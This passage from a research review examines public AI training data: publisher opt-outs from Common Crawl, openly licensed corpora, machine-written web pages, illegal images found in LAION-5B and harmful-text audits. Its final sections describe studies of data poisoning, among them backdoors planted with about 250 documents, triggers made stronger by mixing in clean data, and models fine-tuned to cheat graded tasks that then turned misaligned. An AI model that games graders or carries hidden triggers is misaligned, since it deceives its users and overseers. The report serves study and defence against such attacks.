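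Skrenta's reply confirms much of what *The Atlantic* found. Common Crawl hides articles from its index but leaves the files that contain them in place. This affects someone who looks up a single page. But corpus builders usually download whole snapshots, which still include the hidden articles, so hiding them does very little for a publisher worried about AI training.

In Common Crawl's favor, Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reports a statement by BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, that Common Crawl was removing more than 2 million Dutch news articles at BREIN's request. It is unclear what that removal involves, given Skrenta's account of the files. Overall, the evidence suggests that Common Crawl stops crawling sites when publishers ask, but that publishers cannot count on it to delete what it has already collected.

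The publishers became more forceful in 2026. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* reported in April that 20 of them, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out through the News/Media Alliance. The group's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* calls on Common Crawl to delete articles on request, prohibit AI uses in its terms, and warn users of the registry that unauthorised use would breach those terms. The existing terms require people who use the archive for AI to cover Common Crawl's legal risks, which the group sees as a tacit admission that such uses may be unlawful.

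In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's assurances to publishers amounted to misrepresentation. The letter also argued that copyright is not an opt-out system, so a crawler should ask permission first. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. In *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to Common Crawl's mailing list that week, Skrenta (2026) said the organisation was still refining its registry and helping to develop shared standards for website owners' preferences.

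Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have agreed to obey a single robots.txt instruction against AI training, so a site owner will no longer need a separate rule for each company. Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* points out that the instruction cannot undo past collection. Anthropic already follows it, and Microsoft plans to start in February 2027.

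### Other ways to run a shared dataset

In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* recommended that AI developers support dedicated organisations to filter Common Crawl openly and keep the filtered data up to date. For the longer term, it recommended that developers rely less on crawls and more on data that people had deliberately created and curated. Most of the newer projects are closer to the second approach.

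Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, launched OpenWALDO in August 2026 with sponsorship from his company, CIQ. Volunteers and companies are meant to build one public corpus together, the way programmers build open-source software. Contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their material. An "AI bill of materials" would link each source and its licence to the selections made from it, the training runs that used those selections and the finished models. If a source turned out to have the wrong licence, any developer could check which models had been trained on it.

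This would improve on the usual dataset page, which has no record of where the data went next. But the launch announcement, OpenWALDO (2026), gives no size for the corpus and names no model trained on it, so OpenWALDO is so far mainly a project that people can join. Kurtzer argues that Linux won trust because anyone could inspect it. The comparison is limited, because a bug in an operating system often causes a failure that somebody reports, while a bad document among billions may never cause a visible failure.

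The Mozilla Foundation launched Mozilla Data Collective in November 2025, and the collective has since become a separate British company. It vets every organisation that wants to contribute and reviews every dataset before publication. In September 2026 it reported 1,700 datasets in more than 450 languages, and a further $5 million from Mozilla. Its checks, like EleutherAI's, emphasise the right to use the data rather than the data's safety.

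Since July, contributors in seven countries have been able to charge for their data. Mozilla Data Collective (2026) says they set the price and keep all of it, while the buyer pays a further 5% to the platform. The platform would have to sell $20 million of licences to earn $1 million in fees, so it may need outside funding for some time. It says annualised revenue has reached nine times its target, but doesn't say what the target was. Data behind a paid licence is no longer public in the ordinary sense. The platform plans to spend some of the new money on larger text corpora in European, African and South Asian languages, but for now it is no substitute for a web-scale corpus.

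Governments also pay for text. The GPT-NL project has published its public corpus, and van Oort and colleagues say that the Dutch text in it appears in no other pretraining corpus. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that Dutch publishers would also supply the archives of more than 30 titles for training the model, which the project expected to double its high-quality Dutch text. The agreement secures the publishers' consent in advance, which Common Crawl never did. However, the archives are not included in the public corpus, so outside researchers cannot inspect a large part of the training data.

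Germany's economics ministry funded Soofi S, a German and English model trained on about 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list each source, its size and how many times the model trained on it, along with sources they considered but left out. For commercially licensed sources, they give only totals and proportions. They have published scripts for rebuilding the mixture and promise to release their intermediate materials where the source licences permit. An outsider can see how much each source contributed, but would need to buy some of the text to repeat the training.

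The EU has also co-funded CommonsDB, a register of works that are free to use. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* describes the 18-month pilot, which aimed to register 5 million public-domain and openly licensed works and reached about 6.5 million. The register identifies each work by a code computed from its content, so a corpus builder who finds a copy on an unrelated website could, in principle, look up its legal status without relying on the licence the site displays.

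## Can openly licensed text replace the web crawl?

Several groups have built training corpora from text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. Small models trained on the best of these corpora do about as well as older models trained on the same amount of crawled text. But the corpora are much smaller than those used to train leading open-weight models, and they contain little everyday writing.

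### Why people want a replacement

Copyright is one reason to replace the web crawl with openly licensed text. Rights holders have sued many developers, and the damages could run to billions of dollars. EleutherAI cites estimates that paying the people who wrote the text in a pretraining corpus would also cost billions, even at low wages. Legal complaints have also taken research material offline, so nobody can repeat the work that relied on it. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) mentions the MATH benchmark, the Dutch model GEITje, and Books3, a collection of books that many models had trained on.

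Another reason is consent. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative examined the sites behind C4 and two other corpora. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent protocol, summarises the results. In April 2023, hardly any sites used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. A year later, such restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in these corpora, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4 and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

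Newer surveys show that refusals are still concentrated among popular sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited sites for rules that block OpenAI's crawler. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) searched 3.4 million ordinary sites in five European countries for any opt-out from AI training.

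| Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited worldwide | September 2025 | 25.2% |
| 100,000 most visited | September 2025 | 13.4% |
| 1 million most visited | September 2025 | 10.6% |
| Czech sites (highest of five countries) | October 2026 | 3.82% |
| German sites (lowest of five countries) | October 2026 | 0.70% |

Lawenda's main list came from Common Crawl, so it left out sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry showed that such lists miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

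Sites that block crawlers also tend to be more reliable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar and growing gap between 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. The harm to training data so far is less clear. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl, yet the share of FineWeb that scores as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

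These signals are also a poor guide to what site owners want. In the Czech Republic, default settings of website platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs Lawenda found. Depending on their platform's defaults, site owners may have opted out, or failed to, without knowing it.

### Machine-written pages

The web is also filling with text from language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available measurement. The study applied detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected the results for the detectors' mistakes.

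The idea behind the correction is simple. Let p be the true share of machine-written pages. If a detector catches a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction e of human-written pages, the share it flags is

f = p·s + (1 − p)·e,

which gives

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

For example, if a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and flags 24% of all pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (0.24 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 25%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model, with error rates that vary by language, page length and type of site. They estimated the false-alarm rate partly from pages from before 2022, when hardly any machine-written text was online.

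Researchers concluded that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 29.5% for .com pages, but about 6% for .gov and .edu pages. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

The figure includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the web has no human author. Machine-written text can be useful in training, and NVIDIA produces it for that purpose. But NVIDIA knows which model it used and what source text it supplied, while a curator who finds such a page in a crawl knows neither. Old books avoid this problem, but recent code and forum posts don't, even if they are openly licensed.

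### How three corpora test a licence

| Corpus | Size | Main contents | Text from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, about 1 trillion tokens | Code, patents, research papers, official records, books | Excluded |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Old books and newspapers, official records, research papers, code | Used to repair scanned text |
| MixtureVitae | 0.21 trillion tokens | Filtered web pages, specialist sources, instructions with answers | A large share |

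The Common Pile has the strictest test. EleutherAI and its partners accepted licences such as Creative Commons Attribution (CC BY), but not those that forbid commercial use or modified versions. They used a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may apply only to a single photo on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos.

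Pleias relied more on other people's records for Common Corpus. Most of the corpus is in the public domain, so nobody holds the copyright. For old books and periodicals, the team trusted established libraries, or checked when the author lived and when the work appeared. For research papers, it used the licence listed in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scientific publications. It also took transcripts of 2 million YouTube videos labelled CC BY.

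EleutherAI rejected OpenAlex and Pleias's YouTube collection because it did not trust their licence information. It also says Common Corpus lacks full licence records for some documents. Langlais and colleagues say the metadata gives a source and licence for the "vast majority" of the corpus. EleutherAI was comparing a rival dataset with its own, but its objection to OpenAlex is specific, and a cautious developer could leave the OpenAlex text out of Common Corpus.

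Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, accept more legal risk and sort their sources into three tiers.

1. Text with an explicit open licence or in the public domain, along with machine-written text derived from permissively licensed models and sources.
2. Code from repositories where an automated check found a permissive licence. Individual files may still have other terms.
3. Government and similar public-purpose material, which often has no explicit licence. The team argues that using it is fair use.

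For web pages, the team used lists of trusted sites and a keyword search. The search keeps a page that mentions a licence such as "CC-BY-SA", unless the page also contains restrictive wording such as "all rights reserved". The search could let through a copyrighted article with one openly licensed photo, the mistake that EleutherAI's manual check was meant to prevent.

The two teams also disagree about machine-written text. A model can have a permissive licence even though its developer trained it on unlicensed web pages. Nguyen and colleagues put the output of such models in their safest tier if the source material was also permissively licensed. EleutherAI excludes this output because nobody has established whether it can be openly licensed. If courts decided that it could not, MixtureVitae would lose much of its most useful text.

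### Licences the owner never gave

Anyone can upload someone else's copyrighted book and label it CC BY, which EleutherAI calls "license laundering". A program that reads only the label will accept the book. EleutherAI admits that, despite its checks, some such works may be in the Common Pile.

The age of a work can also mislead curators, as the independent researcher Kocur (2026) found in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. The Internet Archive's catalogue dated 13 scans to this period, but they came from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. Another source, an online library of classic literature, contained 79 translations that were still in copyright although the original works were old. The library publishes them under free licences, so including them was lawful, but a curator who went by the age of the original would have wrongly recorded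 them as public domain.

CommonsDB, the EU-funded register of free-to-use works, makes laundering somewhat riskier. According to Common Crawl, an organisation that registers a work signs a timestamped declaration of the work's legal status with a digital key tied to the organisation's web domain. The signature and timestamp show who made the claim and when, but not whether it is true. Because the register identifies a work by its content, the real owner could find a false entry without knowing the title it was filed under.

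The European Commission has also studied the opposite kind of register, which would list works whose owners refuse to allow AI training, and concluded in July 2026 that it could complement the existing opt-out systems. The two registers would help with works whose status somebody has declared, but most web pages would probably appear in neither.

### How well the trained models do

EleutherAI first compared matched 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on the filtered version of the Common Pile outscored those trained on three other openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus, on every benchmark. The FineWeb model outscored it on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model did best on the academic tests MMLU and ARC.

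The team then trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma v0.1. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training compute, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks, and was especially good at code. The one trained on 2 trillion tokens performed about as well as Llama 2, an early OLMo model and DeepSeek's first language model.

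These results show that a useful model doesn't require unlicensed text, but the rival models date from 2023 and 2024, when curators filtered web data less well. The comparison with FineWeb is a fairer test of the data, and web data still did better on most benchmarks. Qwen3 8B also beat the longer-trained Comma on most benchmarks, although it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Comma.

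The second Comma's results may also understate how well a model trained on the Common Pile can perform. The team reused the mixture it had designed for 1 trillion tokens, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. Repeated text is nearly as good as new text only up to about four passes. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller successor with 1.8 billion parameters. It did better than other open models of its size but worse than the models that the paper classes as "risky", a label presumably given because they were trained on copyrighted text.

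Pleias trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus. The table gives their scores on three multilingual tests, with two Google models for comparison.

| Model | Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | Story endings (XStoryCloze) | Cause and effect (XCOPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 350M | 77.4% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 76.2% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Pleias 1.2B | 79.7% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
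| Gemma 3 1B | 79.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |

Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of similar size. That is fair for the grammar test, where the smaller model also beat several with over a billion parameters. On the other two tests, both Pleias models scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and Gemma 3 1B did clearly better on both.

Nguyen and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from MixtureVitae and from other corpora. MixtureVitae beat the other openly licensed corpora on average across ten general benchmarks. In the journal version, Nguyen et al. (2026) report that it matched FineWeb-Edu and came close to DCLM's corpus. The differences in mathematics and coding were far larger.

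| Training data | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Short programming tasks (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 38% |
| Common Pile (filtered) | 6% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% |

Most of this lead comes from the instructions and worked solutions, many of them machine-written. In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, removing this material cut the mathematics score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41%. MixtureVitae also includes GSM8K's official training problems, so its model was trained on the same kind of question. Scores held up after the team removed test questions that overlapped with the training data, so leaked answers do not explain the lead. But a developer could add the same instructions and worked solutions to DCLM's corpus, which would presumably raise the web model's score too. The experiment is strong evidence for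 including worked solutions in pretraining, but it provides little evidence about whether licensed text is as good as crawled text.

### Too small, and short of everyday writing

According to Langlais and colleagues, recent models such as DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. A 36-trillion-token run would repeat Common Corpus 18 times, the Common Pile about 36 times or MixtureVitae about 170 times. Together, the three contain at most 3.2 trillion tokens, and fewer after duplicates are removed. Training on all of them four times would provide about 13 trillion tokens, slightly less than the smallest of those runs. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that Common Corpus alone is only large enough for small models.

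The Common Pile is still large enough for many experiments. Hugging Face's tests for FineWeb, for example, used at most 350 billion tokens per model. A safety researcher could run comparisons of that size on it and publish the exact text with much less risk of a takedown.

Openly licensed text lacks some kinds of writing, and this is harder to make up for than its smaller volume. EleutherAI's models did poorly on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Other researchers have found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. Copyright applies to such pages automatically, and few of their writers think to add an open licence. The conversations in the Common Pile come mostly from technical question-and-answer sites, programmers' discussions on GitHub and a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system.

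Recent events are also underrepresented. EleutherAI collected its text in late 2024, and much of Common Corpus's cultural material dates from the 18th and 19th centuries. Nguyen and colleagues removed English Wikipedia articles on films, sporting events and living people, partly so that models would not memorise facts about individuals. GPT-NL's public corpus also underrepresents recent events.

For now, openly licensed text is more useful as an addition to crawled text than as a replacement. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found that under 2% of pages overlapped. Many openly licensed documents are long PDFs in archives that web crawlers rarely reach, so adding them gives a model much new material. Marin already combines crawled text with openly licensed text from Pleias and EleutherAI.

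### Old text has its own problems

Books and newspapers old enough to be out of copyright often express the prejudices of their time. Pleias examined this problem in Common Corpus. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that an existing toxicity classifier was misled by capital letters and by harmless words such as "army". In one set of old newspapers, a word on common blocklists always referred to a female dog or other animal. Scanning errors make toxicity classifiers even less accurate.

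The team therefore built its own classifier, Celadon. It scores a text from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice based on origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. To create training examples, the team had Llama 3.1 label 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages. Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violence. For each kind of prejudice, generally under 5% of passages scored above 0. Between 0% and 3% of passages received top scores, which the team reserved for the most offensive material.

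Pleias planned to keep mildly toxic texts with a warning and have a language model rewrite the worst ones. Rewriting saves scarce text that a filter would delete, but it falsifies the historical record. Kocur left the prejudice in *Wieszcz-XIX* because removing it would make the models less useful to historians, but advised against offering the models to the public without a filter.

Kocur's results show that his models can reproduce such prejudice. When he prompted them with a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the middle-sized one produced an antisemitic stereotype about tavern-keepers. With neutral prompts, about 12% of the largest model's continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. He read 32 of these and judged 3 to be prejudiced. That suggests about 1% of all continuations are prejudiced, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be several times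 higher or lower.

Kocur also had five language models judge the same kind of output, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. This disagreement is a reason for caution about Celadon too, because its training labels came from one language model that the team had checked against only a handful of human-labelled texts. The Common Pile's toxicity filters may be even less suitable for old books, because their training examples were modern online comments.

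Scanning errors are another problem with old print. In a small sample from Kocur's corpus, 45% of passages were too damaged for him to correct. EleutherAI filters out the worst scans in the Common Pile by looking for improbable words. Pleias repairs scans with a language model based on Llama 3, which may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of restoring them, so some of the historical text in Common Corpus may have been written by a modern model.

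The Common Pile contains many medical and other scientific papers and millions of patents, which probably explains why models trained on it do well on science questions. Some of this literature could also help someone do harm. EleutherAI's filters detect toxic language, personal details and badly scanned pages, so they would not catch a clearly written paper on a dangerous pathogen.

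## What harmful or planted material gets into public datasets, and can screening catch it?

Public datasets have contained child abuse images, pornography, hate speech, propaganda and guides to fraud. Most of this material gets in by accident, because crawlers collect whatever is online. But anyone who can publish a web page can plant some. Screening works well for copies of known images and less well for harmful text. It can fail completely when each planted document looks harmless.

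### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion images and their captions, which the German nonprofit LAION compiled from Common Crawl in 2022. It contains links to the images, so people who train models on it have to download the files from the original sites. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

LAION filtered the links before releasing them, but 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that child sexual abuse material (CSAM) might get through. In August 2022, a Hugging Face user reported a suspicious entry. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

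*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, describes the first systematic search. The researchers mainly compared hashes of the dataset's images with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes from known abuse images, and did not look at abuse images themselves. A cryptographic hash matches only identical files, while a perceptual hash also finds resized or recompressed copies because those changes barely alter it. To find images not on any list, the researchers used classifiers and searched for entries similar to the known ones.

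The search turned up 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one entry in 5.8 million.

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December 2023 that it was taking its datasets offline. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months.

### Cleaning the dataset, the copies and the models

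LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel had supplied another 3,114. LAION already had hashes of its own images, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found and removed 2,236 matches (LAION, 2024). Thiel's list produced 1,714 matches and the Canadian list of 14 million produced 1,129, with some overlap. Thiel's much shorter list presumably matched more images because Thiel had computed many of the hashes from files in the dataset.

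LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but the bound covers only images the organisations already knew about. LAION also used cryptographic hashes, which miss resized copies.

To catch some of the rest, LAION used the original dataset's score for how likely each image was to be explicit. Nearly all the known abuse images scored above 0.95, so LAION removed every entry above that score if its text also contained suspicious words. This removed 65 million entries, about 1.1% of the dataset, or roughly 29,000 for every link on the hash lists. Most of the removed entries were presumably legal. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million entries, including most pornography.

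LAION could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION and delete whatever is missing from the new version. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison does not produce a directory of abuse images. But nobody can make the owners of old copies clean them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data.

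The Stanford report recommended withdrawing models already trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, told Bloomberg that it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* adds that a Berkeley researcher had recently asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a planned retirement.

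It is unclear how much the abuse images affected these models. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the images probably had some influence, but a model can also combine what it has learned separately about sexual activity and about children. Removing only the abuse images therefore might not prevent a model from generating new ones.

Several large companies now scan their training data for known child sexual abuse images. Amazon's scans led to hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), Amazon removed the material before training. The company said it had deliberately set a loose threshold that produced a high percentage of false positives, so the true number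 of abuse images is unknown. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, objects that the press and politicians treated Amazon's reports for months as a surge in AI-generated images, when none of the reports were of such images.

NCMEC could not act on the reports because Amazon had no details of where the images came from. The Stanford researchers could report the exact URLs of the images they found because LAION-5B is a list of links.

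### Harmful text

Web text has nothing like these hash lists, so auditors have to judge what each page says. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. "Toxic" pages promote or assist harm, such as a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. "Topical" pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, such as an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat.

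| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm, extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: misinformation and bias | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: any kind | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical: any kind | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

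FineWeb has less than half as much toxic sexual material as raw Common Crawl but more of every other kind of toxic text, so its total is almost as high. Quality filters remove many shopping pages and keep articles, which probably raises the share of harmful articles as well as useful ones. C4 has about half as much toxic text as FineWeb, but the word list its builders used also deleted many harmless pages.

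These percentages are approximate. Mendu and colleagues tested the labelling on 491 pages that two experts had checked. It caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic. But they had deliberately included many harmful pages in the test set, and false alarms make up a larger share of the toxic labels when nearly all pages are harmless. Suppose 4% of a crawl is toxic and the labelling wrongly flags just 1% of the other pages. It would then label 4.1% of all pages as toxic (0.79 × 4% + 0.01 × 96%), and nearly a quarter of those labels would be wrong. The audit also covered only English.

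GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a small classifier, HarmFormer. Judged against GPT-4o's labels, HarmFormer catches 81% of toxic pages overall but only 44% of those promoting hate or violence. Of the pages it flags for hate or violence, 41% are false alarms. Many of its mistakes are on news reports that describe violence without endorsing it. The audit's five categories do not include dangerous technical knowledge.

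Even a sample of a million pages can easily miss rare material. For *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) therefore built a searchable index of all the German, French, Italian and Swiss German text in a filtered version of FineWeb2, about 1.5 terabytes. Every search they report took under two seconds. Safety researchers can use an index like this to look for a particular phrase, including misspelled versions, and read the surrounding text. But they have to know what to search for, which is a serious handicap when somebody has deliberately hidden the material.

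### Planted documents

People can plant material in public datasets because nobody approves web pages before a crawler collects them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues give the example of Pravda, a Moscow-based disinformation network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and filled search results and crawls with pro-Kremlin text.

In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described another weakness in datasets made of links. The curator checks the content at each address once, but users download it months or years later, when whoever controls the address may have replaced it. The researchers also warned that a snapshot of a site anyone can edit can capture a malicious change before other editors undo it.

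LAION responded by computing a hash for each image in LAION-5B, so that users could reject files that had changed. It later used the same hashes to find abuse images. The hashes protect users only against changes made after LAION computed them in early 2023. If someone had replaced an image before then but after LAION compiled the links in the summer of 2022, LAION would have recorded the replacement as the correct version. Corpora like FineWeb contain the text itself, so changing a page after the crawl has no effect on them, but any text planted before the crawl is still there.

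*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size tested. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large corpora much harder to poison. The study pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If each planted document had 1,000 tokens, the planted text would be about one token in 24,000 of the smallest dataset and one in a million of the largest.

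In the study's main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and a more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, might need more documents. Marin's planned run of 18 trillion tokens is also about 70 times as long as the longest run in the study, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant at that scale. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker's web pages would first have to get through the dataset builder's text extraction, quality filters and deduplication.

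Even so, the result means that spot checks would probably miss planted documents. If 250 of them were among the 16.38 billion documents left in Marin's collection after deduplication, a random sample of a million documents would have about a 1.5% chance of including any. Curators therefore have to screen every document with a program, which can reject only documents that look suspicious.

### When every document looks harmless

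Training data can make a model misbehave even if every example in it is good advice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on datasets of about 1,000 such examples each. One dataset encouraged researchers to keep and share their data, which is good practice in science. Models trained on it also encouraged keeping and sharing the private data of mobile app users. Another dataset covered selecting breeding animals by sex, and models trained on it became much more likely to recommend treating people differently by gender.

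| Subject of the test questions | Misaligned answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. A language model had already removed the few training examples it considered misaligned, so this kind of screening could not have prevented the problem. General safety tests mostly missed it because the models behaved badly only on subjects that resembled the training data. In the privacy experiment, adding up to four times as much general safety data did not reliably help, but adding good answers about users' privacy greatly reduced the problem.

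The team designed the test questions to resemble the training examples, and each dataset covered a single subject. The effect is probably weaker in a pretraining corpus, because it contains text about both research data and app users' privacy. The effect is more worrying for small, specialised fine-tuning datasets. The team also found signs of context confusion in Dolly, an existing public dataset of instructions.

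The effect of an example can also depend on the other data in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for users with other names or no name, and trained a fresh copy on the mixture. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

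Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Let u be how strongly the model associates German with the task of continuing number lists, and v how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Every planted example has both features, so those examples only teach the model that

u + v = 1.

Many values of u and v fit, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. An ordinary question that mentions Michael has nothing to do with number lists, so the answer depends on v, which is small. The clean examples have the task but not the name, and they teach the model that

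u = 0.

The only remaining solution is v = 1, so the name alone now triggers German. More clean examples enforce u = 0 more strongly, which would explain why the backdoor became stronger as the team added them.

The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7%. It did not rise under an ordinary instruction, so a test using only ordinary instructions would have missed the problem. A similar instruction that was not in the training data produced part of the effect.

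A curator who tests a new data source by training a small model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing the source with clean data. Testing the source together with the data it will join is safer, though the curator would still need to guess the trigger. In the German experiment, however, the effect disappeared without a trigger and required a minimum number of planted examples. Clean data on unrelated tasks weakened the backdoor. The language experiments involved only fine-tuning, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about pretraining.

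### Judging a dataset as a whole

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a whole dataset will affect a model before anyone trains on it. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. This gave them over 5,000 cases in which a forecaster could estimate the probability that training would make a given behaviour clearly more common.

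Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly for a forecast. Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing the work. One model searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. Another scores how strongly and how broadly those patterns encourage bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these scores with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier experiments and how often the target model showed it before training.

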